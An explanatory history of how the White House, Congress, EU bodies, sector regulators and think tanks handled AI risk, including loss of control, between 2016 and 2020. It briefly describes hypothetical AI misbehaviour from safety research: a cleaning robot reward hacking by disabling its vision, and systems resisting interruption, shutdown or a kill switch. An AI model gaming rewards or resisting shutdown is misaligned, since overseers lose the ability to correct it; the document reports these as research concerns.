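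The White House published its conclusions on 12 October, the same day as the Commons report. The council described the idea of an intelligence explosion, which could leave people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". Its account was fuller than the Commons committee's, but it attributed the fear to science fiction and to "some influential industry leaders". The council did not mention in that passage that academics such as Bostrom and Russell had made the argument in detail, although it cited a survey by Bostrom elsewhere.

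It then said that long-term concerns should have little impact on policy. It judged that general AI was at least decades away, and that the right policies for the near to medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said prudence called for "some attention" to the possibility of harmful superintelligence, but that this possibility should not be the main driver of policy.

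That attention consisted of research and monitoring. The research was on longer-term capabilities and how to manage the challenges they might bring. For monitoring, the council recommended that its AI subcommittee report regularly to senior officials on progress towards agreed milestones, that the government watch AI in other countries, and that companies keep the government informed. The administration that was supposed to start this monitoring had just over three months left in office. The council noted that monitoring would become harder if competition made companies more secretive, but it proposed no duty to disclose anything and didn't say what officials should do if AI reached a milestone.

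The White House gave jobs a higher priority than superintelligence. The council recommended a follow-up study of automation by the end of the year, and staff from five White House offices produced *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) by 20 December.

### Safety research in the two documents

In its section on safety and control, the council said that practitioners should not deploy a system unless they could be justifiably confident that it was safe and controllable. It illustrated the difficulties with a cleaning robot, the running example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision, an instance of "reward hacking". A robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones can't ask its owner about every object, so its makers need "scalable oversight", a way to keep it behaving well when people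 can check only some of its decisions.

The Future of Humanity Institute had listed both problems among four research topics that it called "shovel ready" and especially promising for long-term concerns. The other two were keeping an AI from resisting interruption and getting it to infer what people want without being told. The same research could therefore appear in one document as preparation for superintelligence and in another as advice about household robots. This helped it win official support, but readers who saw only the robot example would have had little idea why an institute devoted to humanity's survival cared about the research.

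The council was more direct in a companion document, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The fourth of its seven strategies was to ensure that AI systems were safe and secure, and most of that concerned explanation, trust, testing and cyberattacks. The last paragraph was headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It considered systems that might eventually rewrite much of their own software, and called for four kinds of research:

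- systems that monitor themselves and check that their behaviour still matches their designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- methods for a system to learn its users' values and intentions
- values that a system provably cannot change when it modifies itself

These are close to the requests of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Jason Matheny, the head of an intelligence research agency, was one of the two leaders of the task force behind the plan, and had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. That may help explain why the paragraph is there, but the plan doesn't identify who drafted it. The paragraph didn't specify a budget, a deadline or a responsible agency. Elsewhere in the plan, the council recommended long-term research towards general AI, so the government was proposing to help build the technology as well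 as make it safe.

### Obama's remarks and the reaction

Barack Obama discussed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with *Wired* magazine that month. He said general AI was still a reasonably long way off and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. One of his examples was an algorithm whose only job was to obtain nuclear codes and launch missiles. Such a program could be narrow AI and still kill millions of people, so it does not fit the usual division between modest near-term harms and catastrophic long-term ones.

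Like the council, Obama thought it somewhat prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". If it took three or five decades to arrive, he said, later generations were "going to be able to see it coming and figure it out". His confidence depended on a long interval between the first clear signs of general intelligence and its arrival.

Technology journalists noticed the council's main conclusion at once. Engadget quoted the "little impact" sentence in *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016). MIRI was among those with the most reason to object, but it called the result "very promising" and said the recommendations on AGI "strike us as reasonable". That reaction is consistent with MIRI's earlier request for research rather than regulation.

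Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, approved for the opposite reason. In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, Bundy (2017) wrote that the council "wisely ignores concerns about the Singularity", a common name for the moment when machines overtake people. The council did not quite ignore those concerns, since it described them and then recommended monitoring and research. Bundy's remark shows how easily a reader could take "little impact" to mean "none".

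The computer scientist Bill Hibbard was less satisfied. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), he objected that the council had compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing, when the better comparison was the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that officials knew this and did not want to alarm the public. He thought the underestimate had led to weak recommendations on openness, and argued that the public had a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He also wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI systems as it already did nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which went well beyond asking companies to keep officials informed.

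### Musk's appeal to the governors

On 15 July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He said governments normally regulate an industry after people have been hurt, but with AI that would be too late. He wanted a regulator that would first work to understand the technology and then make rules.

Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, said he was surprised to hear Musk suggest regulation before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Musk replied that the first task was to find out. This part of his proposal resembled the White House's plan for monitoring, except that he wanted a permanent agency to do it. A week later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called people who talked up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". Musk answered that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject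 was limited. Ducey had raised the more useful issue of how much a government must know before it acts, but newspapers covered the quarrel widely, and it made the question look like a clash of temperaments between two billionaires.

### Congress, 2016–2020

The Senate's subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" on 30 November 2016. The witnesses were well qualified to discuss loss of control. They included Moore, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had set up the AAAI's panel on long-term futures when he was its president. Safety came up mainly as a subject for research. The chair, the Republican Ted Cruz, was more concerned that the United States might give up its lead to China or Russia.

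In December 2017 Senator Maria Cantwell and others introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created an advisory committee on AI. The bill defined AGI as a "notional future" system, in wording that closely follows the White House's 2016 definition. It never became law. Congress reused the bill's definition of AI almost word for word in the defence act of August 2018, but left out the definition of AGI.

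In the House of Representatives, the Oversight Committee's subcommittee on information technology held three hearings between February and April 2018. The witnesses included Oren Etzioni, who had argued that superintelligence was no threat, and Jack Clark of OpenAI, a co-author of a February report on the malicious use of AI. In September the subcommittee's leaders, the Republican Will Hurd and the Democrat Robin Kelly, published a paper, *Rise of the Machines*. It dealt with job losses, privacy, bias and malicious use, and loss of control was not one of its main concerns. Like the White House, Hurd and Kelly wanted agencies to first check whether existing rules already covered a risk.

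The 2018 defence act also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Three of the four witnesses from the Senate hearing became commissioners, as did Matheny. Congress told them to study American competitiveness, research, the workforce, ethics and the risks of military AI, including that it could escalate a conflict. It did not list AGI or loss of control. In their March 2021 final report, the commissioners concentrated on competition with China and gave AGI little attention. They addressed one catastrophic risk directly by urging the United States to affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

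The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence act. It set up an office to coordinate federal AI research and an advisory committee whose duties included checking whether the programme dealt adequately with ethical, legal and safety issues. The Act doesn't mention AGI, though a committee member worried about loss of control could have raised it there. Congress required the committee to form only one subcommittee, on AI in law enforcement, whose subjects included bias and data security.

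## How did European and international bodies handle long-term risk?

Twice between 2016 and 2019, European Union bodies drafted a warning about AI that people might be unable to control, but both times they cut most of it from the final text. The European Commission omitted the subject when it set out its plans for a law in February 2020. Principles drawn up in California and Beijing covered AGI or superintelligence, but those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which far more governments supported, did not.

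### The European Parliament's resolution on robotics

The European Parliament cannot propose laws, but it can ask the Commission, the EU's executive, to do so. Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group in 2015 to prepare such a request on robots, and the group delivered a draft on 31 May 2016, according to Parliament's study of the proposals, *European civil law rules in robotics*.

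The European Parliament group's draft resolution opened with recitals, lettered statements of the reasons behind it. In recital I, the group warned that AI could overtake human intelligence "within the space of a few decades" and that, if nobody prepared, people might lose the ability to control what they had made, and perhaps to ensure "the survival of the species". This went further than the House of Commons committee, which had only quoted such a warning.

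The committee weakened the recital. An amendment of 26 October 2016, recorded by the monitoring site Parltrack, would have made the danger depend on a failure to monitor AI closely and moved it to "some future point". The committee's final text went further. The recital in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), published on 27 January, raises only the possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". It omits the earlier references to a few decades, the loss of control and the survival of the species, and no longer explains why the possibility should concern a legislature.

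The full European Parliament adopted the short version unchanged on 16 February 2017, as recital P of its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. Members cut text on near-term concerns as well as on long-term risk. Between the committee's report and the final vote, they removed a recital that suggested considering a tax on the work robots do.

Some of the original worry remained in Parliament's requests. In paragraph 3, Parliament called it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times", and in paragraph 7 it asked for research into possible long-term risks and opportunities. An annex contains a model licence under which designers should build in "kill switches" and make a robot's actions reversible where possible. These measures would help with a runaway factory robot, but much less with the system Russell and colleagues had described, which has a reason to stop anyone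 from reaching the switch.

Parliament asked for legislation on questions "foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years", so until about 2032 at the latest, rather than on the problem in its own recital P. According to the expert forecasts that Owen Cotton-Barratt had cited to British MPs, that problem would probably arise later.

Most of the resolution concerns who pays when a robot hurts someone. Parliament suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. This last idea got most of the attention, and in 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against it. Parliament also wanted the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI, whose experts would monitor the field. Such an agency might have tracked more advanced systems, but the Commission did not set one up.

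### The Economic and Social Committee

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) advises the EU on behalf of employers, trade unions and other groups. It adopted its opinion *Artificial Intelligence* on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions.

The committee listed eleven areas of concern, including safety, privacy, work and warfare, with superintelligence last. Unlike the Parliament, it explained the worry about superintelligence, repeating Hawking's warning that general AI could mean the end of humanity. It noted that some experts wanted a kill switch or reset button for a system that ran out of control. It also rejected legal status for robots, because makers who could pass liability on to a machine would have less reason to make it safe.

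The opinion's general answer was a "human-in-command" approach. Its rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the workers' group, said in the EESC press release that people should not only keep technical control of AI but also decide whether, when and how to use it. That is a sensible rule for an employer considering a system to monitor staff. As an answer to superintelligence, it assumes that people would be able to stay in command, which Hawking feared they would not.

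When the Commission announced in March 2018 that it would set up an expert group on AI, Muller said it had fully taken on board her committee's requests, including one for a European code of ethics, according to EU Reporter. As rapporteur, she had an interest in claiming influence for the opinion, and other bodies wanted a code too. There is clearer evidence of influence in the committee's phrase "human-in-command". Muller joined the expert group, and its guidelines included the phrase as one of three forms of human oversight.

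### The expert group's two texts

The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. It gave them about nine months to write voluntary ethics guidelines.

The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 18 December 2018, ended its chapter on values with five "critical concerns": identification without consent, AI that passes for human, the scoring of citizens, autonomous weapons and "Potential longer-term concerns". Introducing the last of these, the group's members acknowledged that the subject was "highly controversial" among them and asked the public for views.

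They gave three examples, each explained in a footnote. One was AI with conscious experience, which might suffer in large numbers. Another was AI that forms its own moral judgements and acts on them, which could make it hard to hold humans responsible. The last was AGI that improves itself without supervision. If such a system builds a series of more powerful successors, the later ones might not keep the values that the first designers carefully put in. This problem was the reason for the White House's 2016 request for research on values that a system provably cannot change.

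The group received more than 500 comments and published the final guidelines on 8 April 2019.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | End of the first chapter, on values | Near the end, after the checklist for developers |
| Examples | Three, each with an explanation | A footnote naming several, including AGI and superintelligence, with no explanation |
| Likelihood | Possibly very low, though the harm could be very high | Uncertain; "many others" think the examples unrealistic |
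| Request | Invest in reducing uncertainty about long-term risks | Assess the subject regularly |

The last row probably mattered most in practice. The final guidelines have seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and in July 2020 the group turned them into a self-assessment checklist for developers, which the European Commission put online. Long-term risk was not one of the seven. The text called for regular assessments but didn't say who should carry them out.

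### Members' accounts of the dispute

Smuha (2019), the lawyer who coordinated the group, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that AGI and artificial moral agents caused more argument than any other subject. Members debated them "until the last hour of the last meeting", and the public comments were just as divided. According to Smuha, most members accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing but disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents counted as risks.

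The journalists Klöver and Fanta interviewed members for *No red lines* and gave a more dramatic account. They reported that Virginia Dignum, an AI ethicist, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. Floridi had already expressed his doubts in a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, where he argued that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible. The section on long-term risk lost its explanations but kept a short paragraph under the same heading, so Klöver and Fanta slightly overstated the change when they wrote that the section had disappeared completely, leaving only a footnote.

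The best-known critic was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group. The year before, in *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, he had urged political institutions to adopt a minimal set of ethical and legal constraints on AI. His proposals included a ban on research that could create conscious machines, which helps explain why machine suffering featured so prominently in the draft.

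Metzinger criticised the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* when they came out. He called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and said that they ignored long-term risks, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He also thought they were the best in the world on the subject. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with him on passages that the group didn't adopt, was also disappointed. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019) quotes Metzinger's complaint that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks had been "destroyed".

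Metzinger blamed industry for much of what went wrong. Companies supplied 23 of the 52 members, and lobby groups supplied another three. He and Urs Bergmann of the retailer Zalando were responsible for defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and he said that industry members had the term removed from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC also described the pressure to remove it.

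The case against industry is much weaker on long-term risk. Smuha noted that divisions over AGI often did not follow members' backgrounds, and the two people reported to have threatened to leave were academics. As a Commission coordinator, she had reason to defend the process, but the journalists' account, which is hostile to industry, matches hers on this point. The group also worked by consensus, so a determined minority had a lot of power over any passage it could not accept.

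The two sides disagreed less about probability than the quarrel suggests. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely but should not be ignored. His opponents could agree that they were very unlikely and still think that machine consciousness didn't belong in a handbook for companies. The draft may have made their case easier by putting consciousness next to loss of control. A member who found the idea of suffering software absurd had little reason to look closely at the footnote on AGI, although a system doesn't need to be conscious to escape its operators.

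### High risk by sector and use

The Commission's White Paper on AI, published on 19 February 2020, proposed binding requirements for "high-risk" AI, including rules on training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. A system would normally count as high-risk only if it was used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and in a way that made those risks likely. A hospital's appointment software would meet the first condition but usually not the second, since a scheduling error rarely injures anyone. The Commission would treat a few uses, such as recruitment and remote biometric identification, as high-risk in any sector.

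This definition spared most businesses the cost of the new rules and made it fairly clear to the rest that they were covered. But it could only classify a system that had a specific sector and use. A general-purpose model that drafts contracts, writes software and answers questions about chemistry has no single sector, and its maker may not know what customers will do with it. The Commission wrote the White Paper before such models were widely sold, and the EU had to deal with them later, in amendments to its AI Act. The definition also did not cover dangers that came from a system's capabilities regardless of its use, and the White Paper did not discuss AGI or superintelligence.

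Researchers on existential risk accepted the basic design. The CSER's *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* supported the two conditions as "a sensible approach", along with mandatory requirements and testing by independent centres. The Cambridge centre based its case on present-day concerns such as safety, security, discrimination and explainability, and suggested some ways to extend the rules later. Like MIRI in 2016, it asked for measures a government might plausibly take.

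Metzinger was less patient. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher from the expert group, complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

### Asilomar, California, Beijing and the OECD

Other groups had already published principles that mentioned superintelligence. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 open letter, held a conference at Asilomar in California. Participants agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. The last five, under the heading "Longer-term issues", include a warning against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, a requirement to plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and strict controls on AI that improves or copies itself.

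Ninety per cent is impressive agreement, but people who thought the subject silly were unlikely to attend. The European expert group, whose members were chosen to represent different interests, could not agree on a much milder passage. The group knew about the Asilomar principles, which its draft named among the six sets behind a study on which it based its own five principles: do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair and operate transparently. Condensing the six sets kept what they had in common, so anything that only one or two of them covered was likely to be left out.

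California's legislature endorsed all 23 Asilomar principles in August 2018, in a resolution introduced by Republican assembly member Kevin Kiley. This meant it supported planning for existential risk, which neither the US Congress nor the European Parliament had done in its final texts. The resolution supported the principles as guiding values but imposed no duties, so legislators could vote for it without settling the arguments that had divided the Europeans.

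In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, issued the Beijing AI Principles with leading Chinese universities and an industry alliance whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The last of the 15 principles encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. In June an expert committee set up by China's science ministry published national principles, which also called for research on the risks of more advanced AI. Both documents cover the subject briefly and in general terms, without presenting it as a matter of dispute.

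The OECD adopted its AI principles in the same month that the Beijing principles were released. Forty-two countries supported them, and the G20 soon drew on them for its own. Under the OECD principles, AI should be fair, transparent, accountable and safe. They do not mention AGI or existential risk. The safety principle covers normal use, foreseeable misuse and "other adverse conditions". A government worried about loss of control could interpret that phrase to include it, though nothing in the text would prompt that reading. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down AI systems that behave in undesired ways. The European Parliament had made a similar request for kill switches in 2017.

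### How many guidelines mentioned long-term risk?

Two reviews are the usual sources for what the ethics guidelines of this period contained, and neither gives a reliable count for long-term risk.

Jobin and colleagues (2019), writing in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, collected 84 AI ethics documents in five languages through search engines and the websites of relevant organisations. Their search ended on 23 April 2019, just before the Beijing and OECD principles came out. They labelled passages by theme and grouped the labels into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. None of the eleven is about AGI or existential risk. Extinction would fit best under avoiding harm, but that category runs from discrimination to physical injury, so we can't tell how many of its 60 documents considered extreme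 risks.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 prominent guidelines and tabulated the issues each one covered. Privacy, fairness and accountability each appeared in about 80% of them. The table has no row for AGI, and Hagendorff wrote that the guidelines did not discuss it. He thought this omission was defensible because he considered the technology purely speculative, but he accepted that guidelines could reasonably consider whether to prohibit some research.

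At least five of the 22 documents in his sample contradict his claim: the Asilomar principles, the Beijing principles, the White House's 2016 report, OpenAI's charter and the European expert group's guidelines. They differ greatly in how much they cover AGI. OpenAI's charter is largely about it. Both versions of the European guidelines mention it, but the experts could agree on only a single footnote.

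## How did sector regulators define the risks of AI?

Between 2016 and 2020, sector regulators treated AI mainly as a new cause of harms they already dealt with, such as car crashes, wrong diagnoses and unfair loan decisions. Their main proposals did not cover AI that might escape human control or cause mass deaths. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, came closest in 2017, when it considered how AI could damage the whole financial system.

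### How a legal remit filters risks

Before regulators can act, they need something their law covers (usually a product, a firm or a use), someone to hold responsible, and a harm that the law is meant to prevent. American road safety officials can order a recall when a car's brakes fail because the car is a motor vehicle, its maker is known, and the law is meant to prevent unreasonable risks to safety.

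Suppose a future AI model could help a novice design a dangerous germ, or could resist its operators' attempts to switch it off. Road safety officials have no power over the model because it isn't a vehicle. It isn't a medical device, because nobody sells it to treat patients, and a bank regulator would be concerned only if a bank used it. The risk therefore falls outside every agency's remit, even though no one has judged it to be small. Officials would be right to leave the model alone, since a court can overturn decisions that exceed an agency's powers.

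Parliamentary committees could look at almost any subject, so they were making a choice when they set AGI aside. Regulators had less freedom, so their silence on AGI is much weaker evidence of what their officials believed.

The lack of past victims matters most before regulators can act, when legislators decide which powers to grant them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they reach any patient, so it can prevent harm as well as respond to it. But Congress gave the FDA that power in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive, had injured thousands of women. Bostrom thought this kind of learning from disaster could not work for extinction.

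### Cars and medical software

The *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), issued by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reported that 35,092 people had died on American roads in 2015 and that 94% of crashes could be tied to a human choice or error. If self-driving cars could prevent many of those deaths, delaying them would also result in deaths, so NHTSA wanted to speed up the technology as well as keep it safe.

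NHTSA asked manufacturers to send it a voluntary letter before testing a system on public roads. The letter would cover 15 areas, none of them about catastrophic harm. They included hacking, privacy, protection in a crash and ethical choices, such as whose safety a program puts first when it can't protect everyone. For each area, a company official would sign a statement that the system met the guidance, that it did not, or that the guidance did not apply.

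The agency could also order recalls of vehicles that posed an unreasonable safety risk, even if they broke no specific standard. This power could matter in a very large accident. Manufacturers were starting to send new software to cars already on the road, so a faulty update, or a hacker who took over the update system, might affect a whole fleet at once. NHTSA wanted a new letter after every significant update and told companies to consider threats to the wider transport system where relevant. Its cybersecurity guidance did not discuss an attack on thousands of cars.

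NHTSA also asked manufacturers to define the roads, speeds and weather in which each system could drive safely. Outside those limits, the car should move to a safer state, such as stopping away from traffic. This is a good way to control a machine whose job people can describe in advance, but the maker of a general-purpose model would struggle to list comparable limits.

The FDA had to deal with software that changes after approval. Nick Jennings had told British MPs in 2016 that nobody knew how to guarantee the behaviour of learning systems in general. The FDA had mostly avoided the problem by approving "locked" programs, which always give the same result for the same input. In April 2019 it published a discussion paper on programs that keep learning, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*.

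The FDA proposed that a manufacturer could submit, along with its product, a plan describing the changes it expected and how it would test and control them. The manufacturer could then make those changes without a new review, as long as it kept records and reported on how the software performed in use. For example, it could use the plan to improve a program that managed healing scars from photographs of skin, but not to have the program start diagnosing melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, because a mistake would be far more serious.

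The FDA used an international scale with four categories of risk. A program's category depended on how serious the patient's condition was and how much the medical decision relied on the program. The highest category was for software that treated or diagnosed a critical condition, and there was none above it for software that could harm a great many people at once. The FDA's remit also depended on what software was for. It covered programs intended to diagnose disease, which counted as medical devices, but not programs that only stored patient records.

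The FDA said it might need new legal powers to carry out its proposal in full. It followed the paper with an action plan on 12 January 2021, according to Lenz's *FDA Continues Discussion of AI/ML Software Medical Devices* (2021).

### Personal data

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had a remit across every industry. It could investigate a bank, a hospital or a police force if the case involved personal data.

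In 2017 the ICO published a paper on big data, AI and data protection. Its concerns included unfair profiling, the use of data for purposes people did not expect, and decisions that nobody could explain to the people affected. It recommended measures such as removing identifying details, auditing algorithms and assessing the effects on privacy before a project began.

The ICO then worked with the Alan Turing Institute on *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, guidance published in May 2020. It describes six types of explanation an organisation might give, including the reasons for a decision, the data behind it and who is responsible. As part of the project, they had asked juries of ordinary citizens when an explanation mattered most. The jurors wanted explanations more in recruitment and criminal justice than in medicine, where they cared more about accuracy.

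Both documents were about people whose data an organisation uses, and did not cover catastrophic harm. Even a regulator that covers every industry can therefore miss risks that fall outside the law it enforces. For example, a data protection law may not apply to a model that designs toxic molecules, because the model may use no personal data.

### Banks and the financial system

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers, sent a questionnaire to 287 firms in 2019 and received 106 responses. Two thirds of those that replied were already using machine learning, according to the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019). The main risks they saw were:

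- models that nobody could explain
- biased data and algorithms
- poor results for customers, and the damage to the firm's reputation
- weak controls
- inaccurate predictions that led to bad decisions

The firms thought machine learning might amplify existing risks but would not necessarily create new ones. Their most common safeguards were alerts about unusual behaviour and a rule that a person must approve the model's decisions. In 40% of the cases they described, the model would switch off automatically if it produced undesired results.

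Harm to the whole financial system is not among the five main risks. Its absence may reflect who the regulators asked more than how serious the danger is. A bank can study its own losses, but it can't easily see what would happen if a hundred other banks used a similar model.

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published 14 principles for AI and data analysis in finance in November 2018. It wanted to strengthen firms' internal governance and increase trust in the technology, according to its press release in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles* (2018). FIGI, an international programme on access to finance, reprinted the principles in *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*. Under the principles, firms should be able to justify any decision that systematically disadvantages a group, let customers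 appeal, and hold automated decisions to at least the same ethical standards as human ones. None of the 14 principles mentions catastrophic harm or the stability of the financial system.

The exception is the Financial Stability Board's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017), which explained how systems that look safe individually could be dangerous together. If many firms relied on the same data and similar algorithms, a shock could hit the group "as if it were a single node", even if it contained hundreds of legally separate companies. The failure of one major AI supplier could also disrupt many firms at once.

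The board's best example was the kill switch, which lets a trading firm turn off a model it doubts. This is a sensible precaution for one firm, but if many firms do it at once, they put the market under more stress and may be able to switch their models back on only if they coordinate. Two years later, firms in the Bank of England's survey counted kill switches among their safeguards. Both views are reasonable, since the firms were considering their own models rather than the whole market.

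The Financial Stability Board had no evidence that AI-based traders were already copying one another in this way, but it thought authorities should start considering the implications before such copying began. This was close to what researchers on existential risk wanted. The board could take this approach without pointing to past victims of AI because its job was to watch for threats to the whole financial system. Governments had created it in 2009, after a global financial crisis that harmed many people.

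The board still kept to its remit, leaving out changes that would not materially affect financial stability. It mentioned superintelligence in an annex on ethics, citing Bostrom's book, but did not connect the idea to its analysis of markets. It also warned that many AI suppliers might fall outside financial regulators' authority.

### The case for regulating by sector

In an April 2017 report on machine learning, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, recommended that regulators deal with the technology's problems sector by sector rather than under a single framework for every use. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence agreed a year later. It said that existing regulators, if they had enough resources and powers, were "best placed" to regulate AI in their sectors, and that an AI-specific law was not yet appropriate.

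There are good reasons for existing regulators to judge the risks of AI in their own sectors. A program that is wrong one time in twenty is harmless if it recommends films but may be deadly if it screens for cancer, and a health regulator can judge the second case better than a general AI office could. The FDA's distinction between scars and melanoma depends more on medical knowledge than on knowledge of AI. Existing regulators also have inspectors and legal powers, which a new body might take years to acquire. And they don't need to define AI, because they can find a car's brakes unsafe without deciding whether the software controlling them counts as AI.

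The peers asked the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, to clarify whether existing law was adequate when an AI system makes a harmful mistake. They also said that regulators might have to ban AI systems from sensitive areas of life if nobody could understand them. These proposals, like the general argument, were about particular uses of AI.

### A model with no sector

Like the European Commission's 2020 White Paper, regulation by sector is weak on general-purpose models because they do not fit into any one sector. A model's developer decides what data to train it on, which dangerous abilities to test for and whether to release it, all before any bank or hospital is involved. The Bank of England called machine learning a "general purpose technology" that would also be useful in areas irrelevant to financial regulation, and it reasonably planned to monitor its use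 in finance.

Imagine that a company in 2020 had released one language model and that three groups of people in Britain had used it.

| Use | What existing bodies could do | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A bank assesses loan applications | The FCA and the ICO could hold the bank responsible for unfair treatment or misuse of data | The same hidden fault in models at many banks |
| A hospital diagnoses patients | The medical devices regulator could demand evidence from a company that sold the model for diagnosis | A doctor who consults the ordinary version, which nobody sells as a medical device |
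| A criminal writes software to attack a power company | Police could prosecute the criminal, and the energy regulator could require better defences | The model's ability to help with attacks, until someone used it |

The sector approach works well for banks. Officials know the firm, its customers and the law, and a bank can't escape responsibility by blaming its supplier. Under Singapore's principles, firms are explicitly accountable for models they buy as well as those they build. Banks therefore have a strong reason to question their suppliers, although a small bank may struggle to get answers from a large technology company.

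The hospital is a harder case. If a company adapts the model to read scans and sells it for that purpose, medical device rules apply. But if a doctor types a patient's symptoms into the general version, the developer can say it never intended the model for medicine. The doctor still owes the patient proper care, but nobody has had to show that the model gives good medical advice.

Existing bodies can do little about the cyberattack until late. The attacker has no licence for them to revoke and won't fill in a safety assessment. The developer could have tested the model for this ability and limited it before release, but none of the regulators in the table had a general power to require this. OpenAI made this kind of decision on its own in February 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the full version that November.

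Supporters of sector regulation could reply that criminal law and better security are the right response to a cyberattack, just as they are to a burglary committed with a crowbar. This argument is persuasive if the model adds little to what criminals can already do. It weakens as the model becomes more capable, because one release could help thousands of attackers at once, and arresting them wouldn't undo the damage.

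Legislators could fill the gap and keep the sector approach by treating the development of the most capable models as a sector with its own regulator. That regulator would supervise identifiable companies and could build specialist knowledge, as the FDA has with medical devices. But legislators would first have to specify the harm it should prevent, probably before anyone had suffered that harm.

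## What did think tanks and research institutes advise?

Institutes that studied present harms asked governments for specific rules, including bans. Those most worried about human extinction mostly asked for research and warned against regulating too early. A few researchers thought the two groups should work together, and some of them did, in a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that academics still rarely work across the divide.

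### Institutes that studied present effects

AI Now began as a public symposium in New York on 7 July 2016. Its subtitle was "The Social and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in the Near-Term", and the speakers discussed decisions people would face in the next five to ten years, according to NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium*. The co-chairs were Kate Crawford, who had just called talk of an existential threat a distraction, and Meredith Whittaker of Google. About 100 experts also attended a one-day closed workshop on inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare, according to the AI Now Institute, the research centre that grew out of the event. The symposium was part of the same White House series as the Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control, so officials heard about the two sets of concerns nine days apart.

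The organisers' 2016 report recommended making AI researchers more diverse and giving marginalised and displaced people a part in overseeing AI, according to a summary by Boing Boing (2016). It also recommended changing two American laws, one on computer fraud and one on digital copyright, so that they would not stop outsiders from auditing AI systems. Participants had noticed that only a handful of large organisations could afford to create and train them.

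A year later, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Report* (2017) went further. It recommended first that public agencies in areas such as criminal justice, healthcare and welfare stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders can't examine, whether the agencies had built or bought them. The reason was due process, since people can't properly challenge a decision that nobody can explain to them. In its 2018 report, the institute asked governments to give sector regulators more power over AI and to regulate facial recognition strictly.

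Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) was more relaxed. Its organisers plan to convene an expert panel every five years for at least a century. They asked the first panel, whose 17 members included Oren Etzioni and Ryan Calo, how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. The panel's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), covers eight areas, including transport, healthcare and work. It leaves out military uses because they had little to do with city life.

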